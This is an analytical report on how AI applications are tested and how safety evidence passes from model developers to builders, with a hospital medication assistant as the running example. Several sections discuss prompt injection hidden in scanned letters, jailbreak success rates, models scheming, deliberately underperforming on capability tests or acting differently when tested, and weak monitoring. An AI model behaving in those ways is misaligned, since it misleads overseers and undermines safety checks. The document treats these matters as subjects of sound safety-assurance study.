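The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares methods of testing. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing, all of which examine a finished application. Despite its name, *model testing* checks the application's claimed abilities, using a fixed set of prompts. In *red teaming*, people try to break the application's rules, and in *field testing*, people use it as they normally would.

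*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. For example, discussing a television series without spoilers stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. An application broke the rules if it revealed forbidden information or withheld permitted information.

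NIST (2025) published example scores for three combinations of application and task. They combine annotators' judgements with testers' questionnaires on a scale up to 10, where higher means riskier:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

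The rows are not comparable because each covers a different application and task. Within a row, the method made a large difference. The travel planner showed almost no problems with fixed prompts but more when people used it. The meal planner did much worse with fixed prompts than in ordinary use, possibly because its fixed test had only eight prompts, all about the same barbecue and several with a dietary trap. The travel test had five prompts and the television test three. With so few prompts, the scores show that the levels can give different results, but not which level is usually right.

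Judging the conversations was difficult even with such simple tasks. In 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgements, annotators could not tell whether the application had broken a rule. A hospital should expect more unclear cases, such as when a doctor has stopped a drug "for now".

In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. The manual explains the elements of such an evaluation and contains no new results.

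### What builders could reuse

In these projects, testers reused questions and techniques from model evaluation much more than they reused developers' scores. They generally reran the borrowed tests on the application, which makes sense because the surrounding software can change the results.

| Question about the application | What testers could reuse | What they had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Does it produce offensive or illegal content? | Public benchmark questions | The application's own responses, and cases for local sensitivities |
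| Can an attacker override its instructions? | Known attack techniques | Attacks that fit the application's inputs |
| Is its output accurate and complete? | Standard formulas, such as recall | Realistic cases, with correct answers from experts |
| Does it treat people fairly? | The method of changing one attribute at a time | Suitable profiles and a definition of fair treatment |
| Does it leak confidential data? | Ways of phrasing requests and detecting leaks | Tests for the data this application can reach |

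The Starter Kit makes much the same division. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for undesirable content but none for bias or data leakage, which it considers too dependent on context. For the hospital, the expensive new work is in the third row, where a pharmacist would have to prepare correct lists for real or realistic patients, including difficult cases in which letters are missing or a change of dose is unfinished.

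### How far to trust the results

Language models judged the output in all but three or four of the Singapore pilot's applications, usually with some human review. Judge models make large tests affordable, but IMDA warns that they can be inconsistent, favour longer answers and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. The accounting firm PwC, one of the pilot's testers, had not seen bias in its own assessments when related models wrote and judged the output. But models often make the same mistakes, so a hospital should still compare a judge model's verdicts with a pharmacist's before trusting it. The hospital may not need a judge model for drug names and doses, since an ordinary program can compare a draft with the correct list.

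Most of the samples were too small to reveal much about rare failures. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases when the stakes are high. A test of that size could show that the assistant regularly omits medicines from long lists, but could easily miss an error that affects one patient in several thousand.

The companies in the Singapore programmes also volunteered and knew that their case studies would be public. A company that suspected its product was unsafe had little reason to join. The participants' methods may therefore be better than usual, and other companies probably have the same difficulties at least as often.

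The Starter Kit concentrates on testing before release, though IMDA calls monitoring afterwards essential. Resaro recommends repeating the tests after any material change to the application, and adding live cases that differ as much as possible from the original test data. In the hospital, a new version of the model, a new record system or a newly approved drug would be a reason to test again. The pharmacist's corrections are a convenient source of new cases, but they contain only the errors the pharmacist noticed, so the hospital would also need to check a sample of the lists the pharmacist approved without changes.

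## How strong the evidence must be

Tests with a few hundred cases provide far less evidence than safety engineers often require. McDermid and colleagues mention targets of one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, or even fewer. They contrast these with evaluations of general-purpose models in which jailbreaks succeeded at rates of tens of percent. On the face of it, the models fail at least 100,000 times as often as the targets allow.

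McDermid and colleagues then question their comparison, because whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context of use. The two figures also have different denominators, since a jailbreak rate is a share of attacks, while an engineering target is a share of all operations, most of which involve no attacker. If the hospital assistant followed 30% of hidden instructions, but only one record in 100,000 contained such an instruction, it would follow one in three drafts per million, before any check by the pharmacist.

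A public chatbot faces far more attacks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots, contained well-known jailbreak patterns. At the same 30% success rate, about 3,000 jailbreaks would succeed per million exchanges.

The evidence needed also depends on the stakes. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones. They recommend judging how critical each decision is, as well as how critical the system is. A hospital that lets the assistant draft lists for a pharmacist to check needs less evidence than one that uses the same assistant without the pharmacist's check.

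### What a clean test can show

Suppose an application fails on a share *p* of cases, and testers draw *n* cases independently from the kind it will meet in use. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small failure rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

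*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The last column below applies this bound to a group of hospitals with 200,000 discharges a year.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Faulty drafts a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.2 |

An application that passes all 500 tests may have a failure rate well below the 0.6% upper bound, but the tests alone can't rule out a rate that high. A single failure among the 500 would raise the bound to about 0.95%.

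A computer could run 3 million tests, but someone has to know the right answer to each. If a pharmacist needed ten minutes to prepare a correct list, preparing all the answers would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 working years. The hospitals could instead collect the evidence from real use, but they would need 15 years of discharges without a failure. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, and strictly speaking the count of discharges starts again with each new model.

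Engineers worked out these limits long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish the failure rates life-critical software needs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also examined the alternatives, including statistical models of how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, calculations of reliability from a system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than any one of them alone, but not strong enough for the most demanding targets.

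According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding integrity level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### When the tests are not a fair sample

The 3/n rule assumes that test cases are independent and representative, but in tests of AI applications they are often neither. In the job-matching test, AIDX made 900 reworded versions of 100 candidate profiles. This is a good way to test whether wording matters. But if a failure depends on the candidate's history, the 1,000 profiles provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests.

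The scoring also has to be reliable. If a judge model misses one error in ten, 500 tests with no detected errors provide only about as much evidence as 450 such tests with perfect scoring.

Attackers are a more serious problem because they search for inputs that cause failures, learn from each refusal and share what works. Even if an attacker tried inputs at random, a failure rate of 0.6%, which 500 tests without a failure can't rule out, would give them about a 45% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 500. The attacker could then reuse the successful text, perhaps with a success rate close to 100%.

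For this reason, a single failure rate is a poor summary of security. Reporting how long the red team tried, its skills and its access is more informative. Builders can also limit the number of attempts and the damage from a successful one. The hospital has an advantage here, since someone who plants text in a referral letter may get only one try per patient and never see the resulting draft, whereas someone attacking a public chatbot sees its reply at once.

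### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate failure rates that ordinary tests are too small to reveal, using small language models. In the first, *importance sampling*, testers search for inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then correct for how unusual those inputs are. The second fits a curve to the model's internal scores and extends it to the point where the rare output would appear. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

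A hospital could use a simple form of importance sampling without looking inside the model. If 2% of patients take more than 15 medicines, and 1,000 tests with such patients find errors in 4% of the drafts, this group adds 0.08 percentage points to the overall error rate. A random sample would need about 50,000 patients to include 1,000 such patients. The other 98% of patients still need separate tests, and 500 tests without an error could not rule out an error rate as high as 0.6% among them.

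In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may occasionally get a dangerous one, so they estimated the probability of a dangerous answer to each prompt. The highest probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, and they found this trend regular enough to extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts.

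For the hospital assistant, this would mean learning from near misses, such as a correct draft in which the model had assigned a 2% probability to leaving out the insulin. A company that rents its model may not see these probabilities and would have to run each case many times instead. The forecast assumes that later cases resemble the earlier ones, so a new record system or an inventive attacker could quickly make it wrong.

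### From pass rates to expected harm

Most safety benchmarks don't attempt this kind of estimate. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave principled grounds for the levels. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative.

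They also object to calling a benchmark's failure rate a probability, because it depends on which prompts the benchmark contains. They suggest weighting it by how often such requests occur in practice:

*calibrated frequency = failure rate × real-world prevalence*

The failure rate here is the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. Yu and colleagues illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat.

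Two results in the paper's main table don't match this formula. For violence and extremism, the table combines a refusal rate of 80.6% with a prevalence of 0.79%. This should give 0.15%, but the printed result is 1.15%. For sexual content, a refusal rate of 84.8% and a prevalence of 5.93% should give 0.90%, but the printed result is 0.12%. The paper's appendix reveals the cause, which is that the main table swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results but leaves the prevalences in place. With the appendix's refusal rates, the formula gives:

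| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Main table's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.0011% (1 in 91,000) | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.0069% (1 in 15,000) | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.12% (1 in 830) | 1.15% |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1.15% (1 in 87) | 0.12% |

The most frequent category is therefore sexual content, not violence. The main point still holds after this correction, because categories with refusal rates between 81% and 98% differ a thousandfold in expected frequency.

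The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. This is doubtful, because an ordinary message in one of these categories may be much milder than a prompt written to test a safeguard. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and present the figures as a rough illustration. They also suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in use. This seems too general, because tests with deliberately difficult conversations, like OpenAI's, may overstate that risk.

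Frequency alone also leaves out severity. Yu and colleagues include severity in a second example, which estimates what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users each year. They multiply 3.65 million yearly queries by a 1% share of jailbreak attempts, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance of legal action and damages of $31,591 per case. The result is about $14,000, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

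The damages figure is the middle of past court awards on a logarithmic scale. Some awards run into the millions, so the average is probably many times higher, and expected loss should be calculated from the average. Similarly, most medication errors do little harm but a few kill, so a builder who assigned every error the severity of a typical one would underestimate the danger.

Total harm also depends on how many people use a product. Yu and colleagues tested models on mental-health conversations with fictional US teenagers. In a scenario about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated total burden was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health ministry might care most about that total, while a hospital choosing between the models should compare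 the risk per patient.

### The hospital's annual risk

The same kind of multiplication works better for the hospital assistant, because the hospitals can measure most of the factors themselves. Take the group with 200,000 discharges a year, and count only errors that involve a high-risk drug such as insulin or a blood thinner:

*200,000 discharges × 5% with a high-risk drug × 1% of those drafts wrong × 10% of errors missed by the pharmacist = 10 errors a year reaching patients*

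In other words, 10,000 patients go home with a high-risk drug, the assistant makes a mistake in 100 of their drafts, and the pharmacist catches 90 of the mistakes. That is one error in 20,000 discharges, or 50 times the one-in-a-million target. The figures are only assumptions, and changing them makes a large difference:

| Change to the assumptions | Errors a year reaching patients |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
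| 0.1% of drafts wrong | 1 |
| 0.6% of drafts wrong, the most that 500 clean tests leave plausible | 6 |
| 10% of patients take a high-risk drug | 20 |
| Pharmacist misses 30% of errors | 30 |
| Comparison program first catches 90% of errors; pharmacist misses 10% of the rest | 1 |
| Same program, but pharmacist misses half of the rest | 5 |
| 10% of patients take a high-risk drug, 2% of drafts wrong, pharmacist misses 30% | 120 |

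The factors can also affect one another. If a new model reduced wrong drafts from 1% to 0.2%, the pharmacist would see far fewer mistakes and might become less alert. If the pharmacist then missed 40% of errors instead of 10%, eight errors a year would still reach patients, only 20% fewer than before, even though wrong drafts had fallen by 80%.

Each factor needs its own evidence. The hospitals can find the share of patients on high-risk drugs in their records. They can estimate the error rate by testing the finished assistant on such patients, and the pharmacist's miss rate by planting errors in drafts. If the pharmacist missed 10 of 100 planted errors, the true miss rate could plausibly range from about 5% to 18%, so the estimate would be 5 to 18 errors a year instead of 10. A model developer's system card contains none of these numbers, though it may help the hospitals decide which errors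 to plant.

Breaking the risk down in this way also reduces the number of tests needed. With the pharmacist's check, the assistant could get 0.02% of the high-risk drafts wrong and still meet the one-in-a-million target for these errors. Showing this takes about 15,000 error-free tests instead of 3 million. If the comparison program also caught 90% of the errors, the assistant could get 0.2% of these drafts wrong, and 1,500 error-free tests would be enough. The builder can rely on these lower numbers only after measuring how often the two checks fail on the same drafts.

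Ten errors a year could injure fewer than ten patients, because a family doctor may notice a mistake in time. Doctors also make mistakes when they write discharge lists by hand. If 30 comparable errors a year reached patients before the hospitals introduced the assistant, 10 would be an improvement, but the hospitals can only know this if they first measured the error rate of the old process.

### Evidence from careful development

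Engineers of critical systems test the software and also control how people build it. According to McDermid and colleagues, much of the confidence in a critical component of a traditional system comes from rigorous development, while confidence in a general-purpose model comes from evaluating it after development and then refining it.

The methods can be fairly ordinary. Bloomfield and Rushby say that aircraft software teams rely mainly on code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, with very little mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, but they report no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify software against its specification. They attribute the software-related accidents to flawed requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not deal adequately with a fault in a single sensor.

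This record is good evidence of careful development, but it doesn't establish a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods. The US National Academies also warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

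Experts therefore have to judge how much a careful process is worth, and their doubts limit what they can claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, analyse this problem. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a program fails less than once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the other 1% stands for a program that always fails, so the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as:

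*1% + (99% × 0.001%) ≈ 1%*

The expert's doubt matters far more than the low failure rate. Testing can help, because even a short test would expose a program that always fails. If tests had ruled out any failure rate above 0.6%, the 1% doubt would add only 0.006%, and the total would be about 0.007%, or one failure in 14,000 uses. This is much lower than either kind of evidence could support alone but still far above one in a million, consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion.

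Careful development offers less reassurance about a language model than about the comparison program. A reviewer can trace each of the program's requirements to a few lines of code and check every path through them, but nobody can do this for the model's summary of a surgeon's note. Records of the model's training data and methods may show that its developer worked carefully, but not how often the model will leave out insulin.

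### How far one developer's evidence reaches

The evidence on the most serious model risks is weaker still, and developers mostly express it in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its argument includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. An engineer can't multiply these likelihoods as in the hospital example, because one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%.

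Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, an independent evaluator. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

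Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more non-public data for a second review in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

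A safety argument based on a model's limited ability also stops holding as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that models score too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for those tests to measure further progress.

More tests may not help if a model can tell that it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this concern in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough. Anthropic also acknowledges in its August report that such awareness may be more common than it believes. If a model behaves better during tests, the tests aren't a representative sample of its behaviour, so the 3/n rule fails however large n is.

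Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to the same blogger, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters it uses against chemical and biological misuse. If the hospital's comparison program missed 0.1% of errors while running but stopped unnoticed for 1% of the year, its overall miss rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times as high. The builder could guard against this by sending the program a draft with a known error every hour and alerting staff whenever it failed to flag the error.

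## What a model developer hands over to an application builder

The hospital assistant's builder can measure many failure rates itself but depends on the model developer for information about the model. Customers who buy valves, brake controllers or railway signals are in the same position, and the makers supply each part with documents that state what the customer may rely on and what the customer must do in return.

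### How other industries sell safety-relevant parts

Under IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, the supplier of a part writes a *safety manual*. The manual identifies the exact version of the part and describes what it does, how it can fail and how often, and how the customer should install, test and maintain it.

Suppose a valve has to shut off a chemical when the pressure gets too high. A valve that has stuck open looks normal until someone needs it, so the plant has to test it regularly. For rare failures, engineers use an approximation:

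*average chance of failing when needed ≈ rate of hidden failures × time between tests ÷ 2*

Engineers estimate the chance that a valve will fail when needed by multiplying its rate of hidden failures by the time between tests, then dividing by two because a hidden failure goes unnoticed, on average, for half that time. For a valve with one hidden failure per million hours, the chance is about 0.4% if the plant tests it every year and about 2.2% if the plant tests it every five years. The yearly test is an *assumption of use*, a condition under which the supplier's safety claim holds.

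The car safety standard ISO 26262 calls a part that engineers analyse without a particular vehicle in mind a *safety element out of context*. The supplier records its assumptions about the vehicle, and the carmaker checks whether they hold for its own design. If the supplier of a brake controller assumed that the car would warn the driver of a fault within one second, and the car takes three, someone has to change the car or the controller, or show that the delay is harmless.

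Under the railway standard EN 50129, a supplier can set *safety application conditions* that the railway has to show it meets. For instance, an axle counter counts the wheels entering and leaving a section of track to determine whether the section is empty. If staff reset the counter to zero while a train is in the section, the occupied track appears free. The supplier can therefore require staff to check the track before every reset.

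A *component safety case* also contains the argument and evidence for the supplier's claim, so that customers can build their own safety cases on it.

McDermid and colleagues object that analysing a part out of context is difficult in practice. A carmaker could fit a flat electric motor, for example, in several arrangements, and the same fault can have different effects in each. A motor that locks at one front wheel could pull the car sideways, while a motor that locks on the rear axle would slow both rear wheels. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, but a carmaker only has to analyse the one it builds.

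This objection is strongest against a supplier that tries to cover every use. A supplier can instead state a few assumed uses and leave the rest to its customers, but then fewer customers can rely on its analysis. That choice is harder for a model developer, whose product is valuable largely because people can use it for almost anything.

### What builders get with a model today

The system card for Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, is a recent example of what a model developer publishes. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through it section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card covers much the same subjects as the one for Fable 5.1. The hospital's builder will probably find the section on *prompt injection* most useful. This is the term for attacks such as instructions hidden in a scanned letter.

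The table compares a safety manual with Anthropic's public documents on its recent models.

| What a safety manual gives | What Anthropic publishes | What the hospital's builder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Model name, release date and a description of safeguards | Notice of every change to the model or its safeguards |
| Function | General abilities, such as coding, reasoning and vision | A claim about extracting medicines from patient records |
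| Assumptions of use | Rules on who may use which version | Conditions under which a safety claim holds |
| Ways of failing | Results on hidden instructions, harmful requests and misaligned behaviour | Typical errors in long medical records |
| Failure rates | Rates from tests, some of them without the live product's safeguards | Rates in the finished assistant, which it has to measure itself |
| Effects of changes | Comparisons with earlier models and corrections to the card | A list of earlier results that still hold |

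The most important gap is in the assumptions of use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier developers do not currently provide component safety cases. Developers do sometimes attach conditions to their findings. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes its warning about the model's hacking ability conditional on "the right tools and access". A builder can use this as a reason to withhold those tools, but the warning is not a claim that the model is safe without them.

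OpenAI also warned in Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A good safety manual would include such a warning and also specify the settings in which the supplier does claim reliability.

The terms of access can matter as much as the test results. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, customers had to let the company keep their data for 30 days, and the service passed a broad range of biological questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. A hospital would have to decide whether it could send patient records on those terms. The application's builder would also need to know whether a record that mentions a dangerous infection could trigger the switch, because Opus 4.8 would then draft the medication list, and tests of Fable 5 would not cover the older model.

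Developers write system cards mainly to explain their own release decisions, so the cards make poor safety manuals. Large customers may get more information under confidential contracts, but a small software company probably has to work with what is public.

### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tried to use one developer's safety case as a component safety case, in an exercise mainly meant to test a method for showing that decision-makers understand safety arguments. For 12 weeks, a team of four with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy played the experts who wrote the safety argument for RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker, and the manager who had to rely on it.

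RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people, for example in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to speed up software development. Barrett and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it, although it was no longer a leading model by the time of the trial.

RobotCorp already had a safety case for code written by people, so the team concentrated on new dangers from the agent, mainly *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with the company's. RobotCorp considered any death, more than one injury, or a loss above $10 million unacceptable.

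In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary abilities. The evidence came from tests of how well the model could act unnoticed and understand its own situation.

RobotCorp could not simply adopt this argument, partly because Google DeepMind had made it only for use inside Google. The argument assumed that Google's staff and systems would oversee the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it was an argument about these controls, although Google DeepMind had presented it as one about the model's inability. RobotCorp would get the model without the controls, like a plant that buys a valve whose low failure rate depends on inspections by the manufacturer's staff.

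The threshold for harm was also far too high. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its safety case, so Barrett and colleagues took it to mean losses above $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. A loss of that size would be 46 times RobotCorp's limit but would not contradict Google DeepMind's claim under that definition.

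Finally, the safety case had unresolved *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. For example, a model might cause harm without hiding anything, by acting faster than its overseers could respond. It might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind had identified some of them itself.

The April review that first examined these defeaters, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026), also reports that six reviewers could not tell which system Google DeepMind's claim was about. It could have been the language model alone, the model with its tools, memory and filters, or the whole arrangement, including the people overseeing it. The reviewers sketched a typical internal deployment with 11 components and found that Google DeepMind's tests covered only one, the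 language model.

An application's other components can add abilities that the model lacks in a test. For example, notes from earlier sessions could give an agent information about its surroundings that it could not have worked out in a single conversation. The term "internal deployment" was unclear, since it could mean deployment within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

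The April reviewers also called the safety case unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, and attributed the gaps to the current state of the field. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for a release decision or had meant it as research. Two of RobotCorp's obstacles, the internal setting and the high threshold, arose because the team wanted to use the document for a purpose Google DeepMind had not claimed. The trial is therefore better evidence that builders lack a suitable document than that Google DeepMind did poor work.

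### How the decision changed

The team redesigned the plan to limit the agent to RobotCorp's product developers and add safeguards that would not depend on the model's good behaviour. These included physical limits on the robots that no software could override and several checks on the agent's code before it could enter a product. The team would not count tests or tools that the agent had helped write as independent evidence.

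RobotCorp's new target was a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. The team divided this allowance among harm from malicious people, from the agent's mistakes and from scheming:

*1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000*

If the company used up this allowance every quarter, the chance of such harm would be about 1 in 2,500 a year. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the target from anything, and they left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that they did not write. Their draft assigns the whole scheming allowance to harm from robot code, which leaves none for harm the agent might cause through RobotCorp's own computer systems, though they note that they had not yet settled this division.

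Nobody had built or tested the new safeguards, so the team could not justify using the agent. Instead, it changed the question to whether the head of product development should pay for more work on safeguards and evidence, and left RobotCorp to decide about deployment later. The funding decision is much less dangerous, because the company can stop the project before the agent has written any code for a robot. But it still requires comparing the cost of the safeguards with the expected gain in productivity, which the team had not done.

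Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both the April review and the trial, so the trial does not independently confirm the review. The trial was also small and set at an invented company. Still, anyone can check the three obstacles against Google DeepMind's published safety case, and a real company with a low tolerance for harm would probably face them too.

### The proposed handover package

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply builders with three kinds of information. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

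| Part of the package | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety application conditions | The assumptions behind the developer's claim and the builder's duties | The claim covers typed records of up to 50 pages, and the application must supply the whole record |
| Failure and vulnerability analysis | Typical failures and attacks, with information about reliability | The model omits more drugs when a record mentions them only once |
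| Data for judging the model as an adversary | Results on relevant abilities for an identified configuration | How often this version, with access to files, can get a harmful change past a reviewer |

The failure analysis would help the hospital most, because the builder of its assistant could enter the failures in the hazard analysis instead of having to discover them. It is also what McDermid and colleagues want upstream work to supply. The adversary data matter more to a company like RobotCorp, whose agent can change software, than to a hospital whose assistant only drafts lists.

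RobotCorp's experience shows why a list of failures would be useful. Late in the trial, the team compared its draft with British guidance on malicious employees and found dangers it had missed, such as the agent influencing staff or helping a malicious outsider get access to the company's systems. A developer with thousands of customers is better placed to collect such possibilities than any one customer.

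The conditions are useful only if a builder can tell whether it meets them. "A human must review every output" would be too vague for the hospital, because a pharmacist might spend ten minutes or ten seconds on a draft. A better condition would require the reviewer to catch at least 90% of planted errors, which the hospital can measure.

The April review asks developers for further information, including the weakest parts of the argument, how long it should hold, and which changes would invalidate it. This information would help the builder of the hospital's application decide where to focus its own tests.

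### Whether a developer could supply it

The main difficulty is that no developer can list all of a model's uses in advance. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) argues that a model's use should determine which risks matter, and gives the example of analysing videos of job interviews. It adds that the risks depend on who uses the output and what they incorporate it into.

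But the developer could write conditions for common *functions*, such as extracting facts from long documents, summarising text or writing code. A claim about extraction would be relevant to hospitals, insurers and law firms, though each would still have to work out what harm an omission could cause. The developer would also have to limit the claim to certain languages, lengths and types of document. These limits would leave many customers without a claim that fits their use, but customers currently have no such claims.

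A broader claim would be much harder to support. Barrett and colleagues think the most useful component safety case would show that a model cannot cause harm, regardless of the customer's oversight. They expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models. A developer could instead argue that its model is aligned well enough to be safe in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues know of no such safety case. For now, a developer could more realistically describe how its model fails than guarantee that it will not cause harm.

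The work involved is less of an obstacle if a developer commissions one review and shares the result with builders. The April review took about four person-months, so 500 builders each repeating it would spend 2,000 person-months. Writing a component safety case would take more work than reviewing one, but the same reasoning applies.

Reviewing a model quickly is harder. The April review lasted three months. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days and Fable 5.1 after 69, so a three-month review begun on either model's release date would have finished after its successor came out. A larger team could work faster, and a developer could prepare much of the package before release.

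Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. The April reviewers accept that developers may need to withhold the layout of their internal systems, details of sensitive monitors, security settings and proprietary tests. They want developers to disclose that the withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. A detailed list of successful attacks could also help attackers, so a developer could vet builders before sharing one, much as Anthropic already vets organisations before giving them access to Mythos.

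A small builder would still rely on a reviewer's judgement about evidence the builder cannot see. That is reasonable if the builder knows which version the reviewer examined and which questions the reviewer could not answer.

Liability may discourage developers more than cost or secrecy do. If a developer published a failure rate, a customer could hold it to that figure after an accident. A cautious developer might therefore promise very little and impose conditions that nobody could fully meet. The hospital's builder would then carry nearly all the responsibility, even though the document it received looked like a safety manual. Builders can resist this only if they have other suppliers or if someone requires better documents. The April reviewers also want the developer itself, rather than named employees, to be the author of a safety case that supports a release decision, because the organisation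 is responsible for the release.

A developer could already supply part of the package, including exact versions, known failures in common functions, and details of its tests. It would have to do new work to establish the conditions under which the test results hold.

### When the model changes

A handover package applies only to the model version that the developer examined. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI applications often depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The application's owner can't freeze the system it assessed. According to McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on the decision to deploy a system and examined later updates less closely. This is risky if an update can replace the most important part of the system.

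The model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Soon after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised the system card because it had changed the safeguards against using the model to develop other frontier models. The new safeguards passed the affected requests to an Opus model. This change would hardly affect a hospital, but a similar change to the biology safeguards might.

Developers often describe a new model by comparing it with an old one. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low, and that it had no new concerning alignment properties. Such comparisons save work and are reasonable for the risks they cover. But a model that is similar or better overall can be worse at a particular task, such as noticing a drug that a long medical record mentions once.

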